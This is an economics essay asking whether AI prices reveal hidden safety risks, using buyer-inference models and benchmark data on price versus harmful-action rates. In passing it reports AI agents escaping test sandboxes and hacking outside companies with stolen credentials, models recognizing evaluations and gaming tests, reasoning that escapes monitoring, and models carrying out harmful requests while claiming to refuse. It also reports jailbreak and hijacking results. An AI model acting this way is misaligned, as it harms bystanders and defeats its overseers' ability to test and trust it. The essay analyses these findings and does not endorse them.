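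The analyst's $7 matches the harm the data watchers expect because the analyst assumes that buyers are rational and therefore break even. Subtracting the price from $12 then gives the harm that the most optimistic buyers expected. At $4.80, the same method gives the commission watchers' estimate of $7.20 instead of the true $8.40. At $6 it gives the right answer, because rational buyers set the price in the safest state, but it underestimates the harm when there is more to worry about.

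To do better, the analyst could find out which kinds of buyers are in the market and solve the full equation, or could count makers instead. At $5, the last maker to enter must gain $3 at its customer's expense to break even. If 77% of all potential makers are active, that maker's type is about 0.23, so the most anyone can gain is $3 ÷ 0.23, or about $13. For this second method, the analyst wouldn't need to know anything about buyers, but would need to know makers' costs and how many companies could have entered and didn't. This would be hard in a real market because companies that decide not to sell an AI agent rarely announce it.

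A buyer with long records of prices and states doesn't need to know the mix of buyers as long as that mix stays the same. If the mix changes, a buyer who relies on the records can draw the wrong conclusion. In a market of rational buyers and data watchers, the price is $2.40 when makers are selling data. When commission watchers arrive, it doubles to $4.80. The closest price in the old records is $5, which occurred when makers were taking commissions, so the buyer would start checking invoices from carriers while its shipping data was being sold.

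### Prices that respond to rumors

So far, buyers have had no information except the price. Antler and Spiegler also consider buyers who receive private signals about the state. These signals are useless if all buyers are rational, because the price already reveals the state, but they can move the price if some buyers have the wrong causal model.

Suppose the market has rational buyers and a second kind, who know that data sales and commissions both cause harm but think only data sales affect the price. These buyers read a trade newsletter that reports commissions half of the time when carriers are paying them, and never when they aren't.

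In state (0,1), these buyers infer from the price that data is safe and rely on the newsletter to learn about commissions. If it has reported nothing, they think there is a one-in-three chance that carriers are paying commissions, so they expect $6.75 of harm and pay $5.25. If it has reported commissions, they expect $8.25 of harm and pay $3.75. The report lowers the price by $1.50 without changing what makers can do. At the lower price, some of the less harmful makers drop out, and average harm rises from about $7.88 to $8.63.

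Anyone who knew which prices go with each state could still identify the state from the price, which is $6 in state (0,0), either $5.25 or $3.75 in state (0,1), and $2.40 in state (1,0). But someone who saw only that the price had dropped from $5.25 to $3.75 would probably think that agents had become more dangerous for some new reason. In a market like this, a fall in an AI price after news of an attack could reflect old risks that buyers have just heard of.

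The effect depends on which causal mistake buyers make. Data watchers would ignore the newsletter because they think commissions are unrelated to harm. Antler and Spiegler prove that private signals affect the price in at least one state if two conditions hold. First, equilibrium prices must differ from those in an all-rational market. Second, for every kind of mistaken buyer, the signal must still be relevant to harm after the buyer has used the price to infer the facts they think cause it.

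Buyers can even respond to a fact that has almost no effect on harm. Suppose that cheaper chips and looser data rules are unrelated, but makers issue press releases when either occurs. A buyer who infers from the price that chips are cheap might reason that cheap chips go with press releases and press releases go with loose data rules, so cheap chips go with loose rules. The first two claims are true, but the conclusion is false. Demand then follows the price of chips while supply follows the data rules, so the two move almost independently. With rational buyers, they would always move in opposite directions, because buyers lose whatever makers can secretly take.

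### Hidden features that help both sides

Some features that buyers can't see are good for them. For example, a software company may offer follow-up support that customers value and the company profits from. In the 2024 version of the paper, Antler and Spiegler also mention product quality that improves the seller's reputation, and safety could be like this. They study a variant in which a maker of type π and its customer each gain πS(θ) from the hidden feature. The most optimistic buyers still set the price, but they are now the ones with the highest estimate of quality.

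Suppose an agent costs $16 to supply and is worth $4 without support. Support brings each side up to $9 in the poor state and $10.50 in the good state. If all buyers are rational, average quality is $7 and the price is $11 in the poor state, while average quality is $7.50 and the price is $11.50 in the good state.

When fully coarse buyers, who expect the same quality at every price, are added to the model, they buy in the poor state. They expect $7.20 of quality and push the price up to $11.20. As in the original model, the higher price attracts more makers. But the makers with the best support were already in the market, so the newcomers lower average quality to $6.90, and buyers lose 30 cents per task. Society also loses, because with 1,000 makers the value created in the poor state falls from $889 to $840.

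There was too much trade even before the coarse buyers came. At a price of $11, the last maker to enter gains $5 from support and breaks even. Its customer pays $11 for an agent worth $4 plus $5 of support, so each such sale destroys $2 of value. In the original model, the last maker's sale creates value, so more trade helps.

Adding new kinds of buyers can also raise quality in one state and lower it in another. If all buyers were initially fully coarse, adding rational ones would lower quality in the good state from about $7.63 to $7.50 and raise it in the poor state from about $6.88 to $6.90. So to interpret a price increase, a buyer would first need to know whether makers gain from harming their customers or from serving them well.

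### When harm costs buyers more than makers gain

The conclusion that confused buyers increase welfare depends on the assumption that harm only transfers money from one party to another. But with prompt injection, a customer can lose far more than the maker saved on defenses.

Antler and Spiegler don't analyze this case, but their derivation is easy to adapt. Suppose that every $1 a maker gains costs its customer $r. Write g for active makers' average gain, so that hidden harm φ is rg. Makers decide whether to enter as before, and the price is now v* minus r times the lowest estimate of g. Combining the two gives

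g = ½[S(θ) − Δ + r × (the lowest estimate of g among buyer types)].

With r = 1 this is the original equation. It has a unique solution as long as r is below 2.

Suppose r = 1.5, each task still creates $4 of value before any harm, and two states are equally likely: a safer one in which makers can gain at most $7 and a dangerous one in which they can gain at most $10. If all buyers are rational, agents sell for $3 in the safer state. Makers gain an average of $6 at their customers' expense, and customers suffer $9 of harm. This destroys $3 of the $4, so society is still $1 better off per sale. In the dangerous state there is no trade, because average harm would be $13.50 and a task is worth only $12, so buyers would lose even if agents were free.

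The market may also include fully coarse buyers, who know the average harm over both states but not how it varies with the price. They therefore expect $10.80 of harm in either state. In the dangerous state they pay $1.20, and makers gain an average of $8.40 at their expense. The actual harm is therefore $12.60, and these buyers lose $1.80 per task. Makers earn an average profit of $1.60, so each sale makes society 20 cents worse off. None of these sales would have happened if all buyers were rational.

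More optimism can sometimes make society better off. If buyers were optimistic enough to pay more than $2 in the dangerous state, enough of the less harmful makers would enter for trade to benefit society again, although buyers would lose even more. Whether the effect on welfare is positive or negative depends on how far the price rises as well as on r.

Harm to people outside the market, such as the victims of failed safeguards against misuse, is a more serious problem. If each task in the original three-state market also did more than $4 of harm to them, every additional sale would make society worse off, but the price would not change.

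### Buyers who ignore hidden charges altogether

Coarse buyers at least know that hidden harm exists. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson studied buyers who don't think about hidden charges until they have to pay them. Their evidence includes a report that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

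In Gabaix and Laibson's main example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and guests who haven't thought about extras such as parking and phone calls end up spending $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to $80. Another hotel could advertise rooms for $100 with free extras. But a guest who learned about the extras from this advertisement could stay at the first hotel and avoid them, for example by bringing a cell phone. If the inconvenience of avoiding them is as bad for the guest as losing $10, staying at the first hotel is equivalent to paying $90, so the guest has no reason to switch. The second hotel therefore educates its competitor's customers without attracting them, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

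Hotels keep the charges hidden if the share of unaware guests is above the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the price of the extras, which is 50% here. If 60% of guests are unaware, a room costs $88. Informed guests pay $98 in total and unaware guests pay $108, so the informed benefit from the others' mistake. In Antler and Spiegler's market, rational buyers don't benefit from other people's mistakes, because the product's hidden harm is the same for everyone and they can't avoid it. AI agents probably fall between the two. A broker who knows about prompt injection can buy the cheap agent and have a person approve every payment, but there may be no cheap way to stop an agent from leaking data it needs for its work.

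The two kinds of mistake also call for different warnings. Hotel guests behave sensibly once they are told that extras exist. Data watchers already know that cheap agents often come with hidden harm, and they have the long-run average right, so a warning would have to mention commissions specifically to help them.

Competitors may also stay silent because the truth would put customers off the product entirely. *The Market for Deceptive Products* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2012) found that a seller who reveals hidden prices also reveals how expensive the product is, which lowers demand. The paper assumes that the visible price can't fall below a floor, so competition doesn't pass all of the hidden revenue back to customers, and every seller in the industry can profit from staying silent.

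The published version, *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2016), concludes that bad products, meaning those that create less value than an alternative, are more reliably profitable than good ones. If a good product has enough sellers, one of them will find it profitable to reveal the hidden price and win customers from the rest. If the product is bad, informed customers leave for the alternative, so no seller gains by informing them. Similarly, in the example with r = 1.5, a maker of dangerous agents that convinced its customers of the full $12.60 of harm would lose them, because none of them would want an agent from any maker.

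## Whether frontier AI markets meet the conditions for revealing prices

Antler and Spiegler's proof that prices reveal the state assumes that makers know the state and that their decisions to sell depend on it. Their result that buyers' errors cancel out over time requires buyers to have accurate long-run records, and the whole model assumes that whoever pays for an agent also bears the harm. Frontier AI only partly meets some of these conditions and barely meets others.

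### What developers know about their own systems

Someone who has driven a car for years knows whether it is a lemon, but a developer about to release a model has to rely mostly on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests.

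A model's ability to recognize tests can make a good test result nearly uninformative. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. A developer whose model passes can be 75% confident it is safe. If unsafe models recognize half of the tests and behave as well as safe models on those, they pass 60% of the time, and the developer's confidence after a pass falls to 60%. If they recognize every test, the developer's confidence after a pass stays at the initial 50%. Even a price that reflected everything developers knew would reflect only these odds.

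Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice they are being evaluated more often than the company believes, though the company still considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment shows up everywhere and has escaped notice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so two honest developers could report quite different figures for the same model.

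A developer could in principle avoid these problems by looking inside the model. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading and writing, are hard to understand, and presents a tool that translates them into text. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how models work toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

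One reason for Anthropic's change is that developers may be losing an easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So developers won't necessarily know more about their products as the industry matures.

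*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers simulate real use, publish the rates of misbehavior they expect, and compare them with the rates users encounter. This could work for failures that are common in ordinary conversations. Tool use, which takes up most of an AI freight agent's time, is the hardest case because the simulation may have to reconstruct outside systems that change as the model acts on them.

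### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. A week later OpenAI announced that one of its own AI systems was responsible (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). The system should have been in an isolated test environment, but it used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers.

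Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that Anthropic started checking its own cybersecurity tests two days after that announcement and found three incidents. One model had reached a production database, another had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) adds that the company reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts, and that two of the three organizations involved didn't know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

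These incidents are weak evidence about the products customers buy, because Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. They are better evidence about what developers know. Anthropic had the transcripts but didn't discover the incidents until another company's announcement prompted it to look, so it couldn't have adjusted its prices or plans to account for them sooner.

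Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, and the same outside company, Irregular, had run the tests for them and for Anthropic. Google's model hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If Google knew for part of that time, its customers were buying from a seller that knew something they didn't, as Antler and Spiegler assume.

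### Why a fact that no seller knows can't move the price

When the freight-agent market has only rational buyers and makers know the state, the price is $6 if makers can do nothing worse than run up charges, $3 if they can also take commissions, and $2.40 if they can sell data instead. If makers have to decide whether to enter before they learn the state, each bases its decision on the most it can gain on average over the three states, which is $12.20, so the same makers enter every time. Buyers can't see the state either, so supply and demand are the same in all three states and the price is always $3.80.

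The average harm still varies across the three states, at about $6.72, $8.74 and $9.14. A buyer who pays $3.80 can't tell which to expect, and better reasoning wouldn't help, because the price gives no information about which state they are in.

The price could still move if some buyers learned the fact from someone other than the sellers. Outsiders sometimes find problems first. Ortutay reports that the research lab Transluce found agents, apparently from OpenAI, that had tried to hack a US Education Department website. But such a discovery affects the price only if enough buyers hear about it and change what they buy.

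Makers also know how much they spend on safety, even if they don't know how well it works, so a price could reveal something about that spending. This would be useful to a buyer, but it is a much weaker signal than the model predicts.

### Does supply respond to hidden risk?

The price might not reflect a danger even if makers know about it. Suppose a defect in the underlying model costs every buyer another $2 per task, and makers know about it but neither gain nor lose from it. At any given price, the same makers would enter the market with or without the defect, and buyers can't see it, so the price doesn't change. Makers' knowledge of a danger affects the price only if the danger affects their profits, for example because they saved money by skipping safety work or expect to pay compensation. An agent's tendency to deceive its user may not affect its maker's profits in either of these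 ways.

Developers sometimes hold back products that worry them. Ortutay reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing such risks. Under Meta's framework, the company doesn't release models it rates as high-risk.

Danger reduces supply in these cases, whereas in Antler and Spiegler's market it increases supply and lowers the price. If developers withdrew dangerous models, buyers would have fewer to choose from and the remaining ones might cost more. A buyer who had learned that cheap agents are dangerous would draw the wrong conclusion from the rising price.

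Few companies can enter the market in response to a change in hidden risk, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report. Existing sellers are large enough to set their own prices and will probably keep selling in any state. The proof that prices reveal the state doesn't cover such a market, because it requires some sellers to stay out and the number of active sellers to change.

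The many smaller companies that build agents on other companies' models fit these conditions better. They can enter and leave the market fairly cheaply, and they know whether they sell customers' data or take commissions. But they know less about the model itself than its developer does. The price of freight agents might therefore reveal whether they take commissions, but not whether the model they all use has a flaw.

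Investors can also make prices less informative. In the model, makers that charge less than their costs must recover the difference from their customers. But if investors cover the losses of a company that wants to grow quickly, its price may be below cost only because shareholders are paying the difference. Suppose investors cover $1 of every maker's cost in the state with commissions, and all buyers are rational and know about the subsidy. Less harmful makers can now afford to enter, so average harm falls from $9 to $8 and the price rises from $3 to $4. An outsider who didn't know about the subsidy would conclude that makers had fewer opportunities to exploit customers, even though those opportunities hadn't changed.

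Shortages of computing power could hide a danger more directly. In the earlier example, makers could serve 50 of the 100 companies in the market, and safe agents sold for $9 and risky ones for $5. If a shortage meant makers could serve only 30 companies, risky agents would sell for $9 even if every buyer knew they were risky. Someone who didn't know about the shortage would conclude from the price that the agents were safe.

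### Averages for harms that rarely happen

Data watchers in the freight market are right on average because their records contain the true frequency of harm. Building such accurate records takes many observations of a fairly stable market, but ChatGPT came out only about four years ago. Developers also replace models so often that a record of one model's failures may be out of date by the time it is long enough to use.

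Suppose an agent causes a loss of $100,000 on one task in 100,000, an average of $1 per task. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a month has about an 89% chance of seeing no such loss in a year. If each company relies on its own records, about 89% will expect no harm from this source, and most of the rest will expect more than $8 per task. The estimates are correct on average across all the companies. But if the most optimistic buyers set the price, those buyers will be the companies that have seen no loss, so the price won't include a discount for this harm.

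Companies could fix this by sharing their records, since 100 of them together would see about 12 such losses a year. Sharing wouldn't help with a failure that hits all customers at once. If the chance of such a failure is 5% a year, there is an 81% chance that four years will pass without one, leaving no company with a record of it to share.

When a harm has never happened, buyers have no records of it that could make their errors cancel out, as the data watchers' errors do. Buyers who rely on records will leave the harm out in every state, while those who rely on imagination may be far too pessimistic in every state. Experience doesn't correct either group until such a harm occurs.

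The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may choose measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have occurred. The evidence is fairly good for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it consists of modeling, laboratory studies and theory. Unlike with the first kind of risk, a buyer can't look up how often these have happened.

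### Harm to people who aren't customers

The organizations that the agents broke into were bystanders to someone else's test and hadn't bought the service that harmed them. Harm to bystanders isn't part of φ, so it doesn't reduce what a buyer will pay.

Prices can even rank agents in the wrong order of safety when some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Suppose a task is worth $12 to a buyer. One agent does $2 of harm to the buyer and none to anyone else, while another does $1 of harm to the buyer and $50 to strangers. A fully informed buyer who cared only about their own costs would pay up to $10 for the first agent and $11 for the second, even though the second is far more dangerous.

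*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses costs that AI companies impose on others without paying for them. Some fall on users, who spend time checking a system's answers and correcting decisions based on false ones. These costs are part of φ and can affect the price. Others fall on people who may never have bought anything from these companies, such as those whose private information ends up in training data. According to the paper, this harm is in a sense irreversible and much worse for individuals than for firms.

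A catastrophe would harm buyers along with everyone else, but the price would hardly reflect that harm either. If each task added $8 of expected harm, spread evenly over eight billion people, the buyer's share would be a billionth of a dollar. Buyers would also bear their share of the harm from other people's tasks whether or not they bought anything. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, quotes one who makes the same argument about developers. The expert says developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from very powerful AI, but nobody could hold them liable if it caused human extinction, so they spend too little on safety "because of privatized profits but socialized harms".

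Buyers may still care about harm to strangers, or worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. Governments can also make developers pay for such harm, which would make prices reflect some of it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks, though lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers them.

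### Do buyers hold different models of AI risk?

People interpreted the same news about the 2026 incidents differently. Ortutay reports that some critics of the industry blame poor security at the companies, while others worry that AI agents could start to pursue goals of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

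These resemble the subjective models of the broker and the accountant. A buyer who thinks only about security will expect the danger to pass once the companies repair their test environments. A buyer who thinks only about the models' behavior will expect the same tendencies in the product on sale. Each has part of the explanation, and they would probably disagree about what a lower price meant.

Experts also emphasize different causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert stresses competition between developers, while another stresses how exposed computing infrastructure providers are and how little accountability there is at that level. But experts aren't typical buyers, and someone who names one risk may not be ignoring the others.

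Surveys of how worried companies or the public are wouldn't settle the question either. In the freight market, all four kinds of buyer expect the same harm on average, so they would all give the same answer if asked how much harm agents usually do. They differ only in what they conclude from a particular price. To detect that difference, researchers would have to show people a price cut and ask what they thought had caused it and how much harm they now expected. Such direct evidence seems scarce for AI buyers, so this condition is plausible but poorly tested.

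### Too little safety with nothing hidden

Even if every buyer could see exactly how safe a model was, its developer might not make it safe enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The companies, not the provider, bear the cost when a chatbot misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer model.

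The provider first collects an amount n of data for safety training. Each company then negotiates its fee with the provider, adds an amount k of its own data, and decides how much to produce. Its cost per unit is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for too little safety training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to each company than the company's own. The first unit of n stands for the model's basic safety and costs nothing.

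Suppose there are ten companies, data costs the provider and the companies $1 per unit, and ρ is ½. The provider's n units are worth √n units to each company, and each company finds it worthwhile to add k units of its own to bring its total to 10. If the provider has half of the bargaining power and charges flat subscriptions, Tsoy's formula gives n = 6.25, which is worth 2.5 units to each company, so each adds 7.5. If n were 25, each company would add only 5 units, and total spending on safety would be $6.25 lower. The companies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately, and the provider receives only part of what its work saves them.

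In this example the chatbots are equally safe either way, because the companies make up the difference at a higher cost. The provider's choice affects the final product's safety when the provider does so much safety work that the companies add none. The provider may then do less than would be best for the companies and their customers together. The companies have stronger incentives, since a company with lower safety costs can take business from its competitors. They generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

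Charging by the token instead of by subscription lowers the provider's investment from 6.25 units to about 4.1 if the ten companies' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). This could be a disadvantage of token pricing, which is the industry's usual practice.

Tsoy finds that, in this model, perfectly enforced minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, although a standard that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market. The model has one provider and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it probably misses both the pressure competing developers put on each other and the harms that worry many experts most.

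Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, also connects prices with AI safety but studies how prices influence the AI agents. In the model, companies' agents divert some of their computing capacity to unauthorized tasks, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. When all the agents divert more, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents also put some value on their company's profits, they divert less than they otherwise would. A risk of losses shared by all companies weakens this effect. The companies' owners can't control what their agents do, but they know from the start what the agents want, so they have nothing to learn from the price.

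## What AI prices show about measured safety

Frontier AI markets only partly meet the conditions under which prices are informative, but expensive models could still be safer in practice. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best data on this in *Lumen-bench*. They gave 30 language models office software, asked them to do things that were clearly wrong, and compared the results with the models' prices.

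### Thirty models and 194,400 requests

Each of the 108 scenarios is an ordinary-sounding workplace request, such as to exclude all single mothers from a hiring process or to delete emails before a court asks for them. Bonás and colleagues put each request into five languages and six versions, five of which added social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department had already approved. They also used two system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for a total of 6,480 trials per model. One system prompt included an instruction to refuse unethical requests, and the other didn't.

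The models had 21 tools for tasks like filtering candidates and sending messages. A tool call was not necessarily harmful, since a model asked to cover up a data breach might use a tool to report the request to the compliance department. Bonás and colleagues therefore discarded trials in which the model only looked something up or filled in no details, which left 16,822. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged that 95% of the remaining calls carried out the harmful request. One of the researchers labeled 83 cases by hand and agreed with o4-mini 89% of the time on whether the action was harmful. In 1,441 trials, the tested model carried out the harmful request while refusing or objecting in its written answer, so a customer who read only the answer might have thought nothing had happened.

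Each price is a weighted average of a model's token rates, one quarter for text the model reads and three quarters for text it writes. The prices range from $0.04 to $11.88 per million tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Models | Median harmful-action rate | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 8.13% | 0.39% to 27.55% |
| $0.32 to $0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 12.90% | 0.08% to 42.28% |
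| $1.14 to $2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 9.95% | 0.05% to 45.99% |
| Above $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.51% | 0% to 1.50% |

The most expensive models did the least harm, but the cheapest group had a lower median rate of harm than the two middle groups. Every price group except the most expensive includes some models that did harm in fewer than 1 in 200 trials and others that did harm in more than a quarter of trials.

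Bonás and colleagues summarize the relationship with a rank correlation of −0.378. To calculate one, rank the models from cheapest to most expensive and again from least to most harmful, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. For n models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

with a small correction for ties. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. GPT-5.4 has the highest price, so its price rank is 30. It shares the first three places for harm with two other models, so its harm rank is 2 and its d is 28. The squared differences for all 30 models add up to 6,188.

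Squaring the correlation shows that each ranking accounts for 14% of the variation in the other. A buyer who picks two of these models at random and chooses the more expensive one will get the safer one about 64% of the time (leaving out ties), compared with 50% for a coin toss. The estimate is also imprecise. Even if the models were independent of each other, data from 30 of them would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.65, and models from the same developer aren't really independent.

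Most of the correlation comes from the six most expensive models. Among the other 24, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.08, and the more expensive of two models is safer 53% of the time. Someone choosing between a $0.30 model and a $1.50 model therefore learns almost nothing about this kind of safety from the price.

The customer's choices also mattered a lot. The models took harmful actions in 2.76% of trials when the system prompt told them to refuse unethical requests and in 13.64% when it didn't. With the stricter prompt, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions in 1.23% of trials in English and 40.22% in Hindi, although its price per token is the same in both languages.

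### Price follows knowledge more closely

Prices are a much better guide to a model's factual knowledge than to its safety. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models to list every fact they could about people, places and other subjects with Wikipedia articles. It scored each model on precision, the share of its statements that reference documents supported, and recall, the share of the facts in those documents that the model listed. GPT-5.4 had 84% precision and 26% recall, for a combined score of 0.402.

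The rank correlation between this score and the price of written text was 0.71, so price accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking, compared with a seventh for harmful actions. There were some large exceptions, such as DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 0.340 at $0.42 per million tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.213 at $5.

One reason for the difference is that knowledge depends heavily on a model's size. Among the ten models whose developers disclose their size, Giordano and Razniewski found a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and score. Larger models usually need more computing per token, so knowledge raises the cost of each unit sold, while safety training mostly does not. Customers can also check a model's knowledge by using it, and will pay more for a model that gets things right.

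Price doesn't follow every kind of capability, though. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well nine models could plan changes to a company. OpenAI's Sol produced nearly as much value as OpenAI's Astra for about a sixth of the cost per run. Anthropic's Fable, the most expensive model to run, came fourth.

### Does capability explain the link with safety?

If expensive models are more capable and capable models are safer, the correlation between price and safety might only reflect capability. Ten models appear in both Lumen-bench and Giordano and Razniewski's study, which allows a rough check. Among these ten, the rank correlation between knowledge and harmful actions is about −0.28, while the one between price and harmful actions is about −0.79. So knowledge doesn't seem to explain the link between price and harmful actions, but ten models are too few to be confident about this, especially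 as most of the worst performers in Lumen-bench aren't among them.

Skill with tools doesn't explain it either. Bonás and colleagues also gave the models legitimate tasks that used similar operations, such as paying an authorized invoice. Models that completed more of these tasks took slightly more harmful actions (a rank correlation of 0.23), perhaps because cautious models also refuse legitimate work. Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful actions but completed only 61 of its 110 legitimate trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro also took no harmful actions and completed all 110, so a model can do well on both.

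A model's generation may matter more for safety than its price or size. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B costs $1.14 and took harmful actions in 46% of trials, while the newer and smaller Qwen3.5-9B costs $0.13 and took them in 2.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 costs $6.50 and had a rate of 1.50%, while the newer GPT-5 mini costs $1.56 and had a rate of 0.05%. Developers have probably become better at training both cheap and expensive models to refuse harmful requests.

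### Measured safety is not hidden safety

All of these correlations are based on published safety measurements. A buyer who wants to know how a model did in Lumen-bench can look up the result instead of inferring it from the price. The correlations can't establish whether price predicts failures that no public test covers, because developers who do well on known tests may also be careful about everything else, or they may have trained their models with those tests in mind.

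The correlations also don't test Antler and Spiegler's theory, because in their market all makers charge the same price and only changes in that price are informative. To test it, researchers would need a long history of prices for similar AI systems and records of the harm those systems later turned out to have done. Lumen-bench has only one price for each model.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation in September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for low prices, with four American models. CAISI tested agent hijacking, the kind of attack the freight broker worries about, in simulated environments. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American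 models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek wasn't the cheaper option, so this case doesn't show low prices going with low safety. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token.

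When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, however, the new model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Its price per million tokens was lower for output ($3.48, compared with $4.50) but higher for new input ($1.74, compared with $0.75). The published results cover capability and cost but not hijacking or jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the new model was still as easy to attack.

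The US government had a stake in these results. President Trump directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results, he said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." That is a reason to want independent replication, but probably not to dismiss the findings. The gaps in the security tests are very large, and in 2026 CAISI reported that the Chinese model was more cost-efficient, which did little to support the government's argument.

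The 2026 evaluation also shows how much results can depend on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro did about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which aren't public, it performed like an American model released eight months earlier. These benchmarks tested capability, but the choice of tests could easily affect safety results too.

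DeepSeek does much better in Lumen-bench, where V3.2 took harmful actions in 0.28% of trials at a price of $0.39. V3.2 is a later model than the ones CAISI tested in 2025, and the tests also differ. Lumen-bench measures whether a model refuses when its own user asks for something wrong, while hijacking tests measure whether it ignores a stranger's instructions. Hijacking tests should matter more to the broker, who doesn't plan to commit fraud. If models rank differently on the two tests, ranking them by price can't be correct for both.

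### Why token prices fell

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects token prices from 2020 to 2026. In June 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 launched at $60 per million tokens read. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost $0.10, or 1/600 as much.

This comparison is between the best model of 2020 and a budget model of 2025, so it exaggerates how fast prices fall within one part of the market. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for budget models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. At the faster rate, prices would have fallen about 19-fold over the same period. Prices for the most expensive models show no steady decline. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 output prices per million tokens as $60 for o1, $8 for the later o3 and $30 for the still later GPT-5.5. A budget model that costs half as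 much as its equivalent did a year ago is therefore roughly following the trend, but a similar cut to a flagship model needs another explanation.

Du attributes the decline to better software and model design rather than better chips. For example, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computing needed per token to about an 18th. Competition also lowered prices, which started falling faster around May 2024, when OpenAI released a much cheaper version of GPT-4 and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 when OpenAI was charging $15 for its own. Du concludes that OpenAI's price had reflected market power more than cost.

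None of these explanations involves less safety work, so they would reassure a buyer who thinks like the broker. But Du's estimate of the role of software and design is a residual, meaning what is left after accounting for measurable costs. If developers had saved money by skipping safety tests, that residual would include the savings. Past prices therefore can't settle the disagreement between the broker and the accountant.

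### Charges that the token rate leaves out

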